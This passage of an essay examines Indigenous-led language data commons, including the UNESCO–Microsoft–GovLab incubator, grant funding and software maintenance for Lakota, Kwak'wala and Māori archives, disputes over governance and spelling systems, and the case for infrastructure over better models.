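In June 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group associated with New York University, opened a programme to help Indigenous communities plan data commons. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* defines these as arrangements through which a community decides together how others may use its data and how the benefits return to it. For example, several Lakota colleges could pool their transcripts and have one committee decide which researchers may train models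 on them.

The programme will give five or six teams six months of training and mentoring. Each team should finish with a proposal to show funders, but the programme will not build any commons itself. The hard part, paying staff for years, comes afterwards. Indigenous experts choose the teams. The announcement requires applications to be Indigenous-led, but the New Commons Incubator's application form also accepts people who work closely with an Indigenous community and can show its support. Under the form's terms, the partners will not collect or use data about Indigenous communities.

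That promise answers the most obvious worry about Microsoft's involvement but leaves open who will pay for the finished projects, and on what terms. In October, UNESCO published conclusions from a meeting the three partners held in New York. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) points out that none of this is binding, that communities still have much less money and bargaining power than companies, and that including people without letting them decide can become "a new form of extraction".

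Microsoft, by contrast, says that Indigenous communities lead its partnerships, and that its method for adapting open models to small languages helps partners build their own tools. Mahelona is more sceptical. In September, he discussed the problems with large companies' "solutions" for Indigenous languages on *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that was mainly about a paper by Microsoft and the Inter-American Development Bank.

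History supports the critics, but a community need not refuse all dealings with large companies. Te Hiku uses NVIDIA's processors and free software without giving NVIDIA its recordings. A partnership is riskier when the company hosts the data or pays the salaries, because the community may then be unable to leave. A community could ask, before joining a commons, for a written right to take out all its data and any models trained on them, then test that right once while relations are still good.

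### Money, people and disagreement

Running tools locally can mean using weaker ones. Small models did very well on Lakota typescript after training, but the largest commercial models get the best results on English handwriting. Small models are likely to do even worse at translation. Agarwal and colleagues' Kwak'wala pipeline begins with Google Vision, so to run all of it locally, a community would need another program for the first draft. A project can also divide the work, for example by sending an official's letters about fence repairs to a commercial service under a good contract and keeping the stories on its own computer.

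Grants pay for most of this work. *National Archives Awards Grant to Standing Rock Sioux Tribe* (Lawrence, 2018) reports a federal award of $325,152 for the online platform, digitisation with six partner archives, and English translations of at least a tenth of the material. Sitting Bull College's recordings of fluent elders, described in Humanities for All's *Standing Rock Lakota/Dakota Language Project*, also had federal funding. Te Hiku's main research programme, Papa Reo, has government funding for seven years from 2020, so it will soon need more. Such support can end quickly, as it did when the US government cancelled the boarding school coalition's grants in 2025.

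Grants also tend to pay for building tools more readily than for maintaining them. Wóoyake's current site went live in 2023 on Mukurtu 3, which runs on a version of the Drupal web software that its developers stopped supporting in January 2025. Kanopi and the tribe have already discussed how to move to a newer system. The tribe will have to pay for that move, even though readers may notice no difference.

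A few people often do most of the work on these tools. Oglala Lakota College's *Recognition* thanks the volunteers who helped add the Lakota language to the college's archive and ranks them by hours. The highest category, for more than 500 hours, includes a developer whose hours were "too many to count". If someone like that moves away, the college could lose the only person who knows how the system works. Communities could reduce this risk by sharing software and staff. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that Te Hiku wants Papa Reo to let smaller Indigenous communities create their own speech tools.

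Running a model locally does not solve the problem of scraped data either. A community that fine-tunes GLM-OCR controls its own additions, but other people trained the base model, probably on many documents from the web. Some of these may have come from Indigenous archives whose communities never agreed to this use. A community could reasonably decide to use such a model anyway, since refusing would not remove anything from the model and the community's own pages would stay private, but it should know about the training data when it decides. Te Hiku avoided the problem by training from scratch, which few communities have enough data to do.

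Community control also leaves open who in the community decides. The Lakota Language Reclamation Project lists separate language resolutions from Standing Rock, Rosebud, Cheyenne River and the Sisseton Wahpeton Oyate. Rosebud's resolution concerns a spelling system associated with the Lakota teacher Albert White Hat, while Standing Rock uses the "Suggested" orthography. In the project's *Lakota Orthography Reclamation*, a Lakota critic notes that the Lakota Language Consortium, which stresses that it never copyrighted its spelling, has copyrighted its dictionary and grammar book. A shared Lakota transcription tool would have to work with more than one spelling system, or some tribes would see it as belonging to someone else.

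Community members can also misuse control over an archive. The people who approve items for a tribal website could leave out a rival family's stories or hide records that embarrass a past council. A distant archive might have treated that family more neutrally. Publishing the approval rules and letting families appeal to someone outside the tribal archive would help. Even so, these disputes are easier to settle among people who can meet than with a museum on another continent.

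### Better infrastructure or better models?

Luke Gessler and thirteen colleagues argue in a 2026 workshop paper, *The Missing Middle*, that language documentation needs better infrastructure more than it needs better models. Wright and colleagues cite the paper for the point that a model has to work within the tasks people do after it has run. The argument carries some weight because Gessler's co-authors include people who build models themselves, among them Antonios Anastasopoulos, who worked on the Kwak'wala software, and Alexis Palmer, who worked on the Lakota study.

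For an archive, infrastructure would include a program that lets teachers correct boxes and text, a standard way to attach access rules to a transcript, and somebody to call when the site breaks. Evidence from the projects supports prioritising these. On the Lakota pages, the choice between hand-drawn boxes and automatic line-finding affected accuracy far more than the choice between the two best models. A better recogniser also would not have restored the line numbers that readers of the Kwak'wala drafts wanted back.

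The argument for editing programs is weaker where no usable model exists. Training improved accuracy on the Lakota pages more than any editing program could have, and someone with a box of handwritten Cherokee letters may first need a model that can read the handwriting. For Lakota typescripts, though, the next useful step is probably a free program that runs the existing model on a laptop and lets a teacher correct its output. A funder could pay one programmer to build and maintain it for several tribal colleges.
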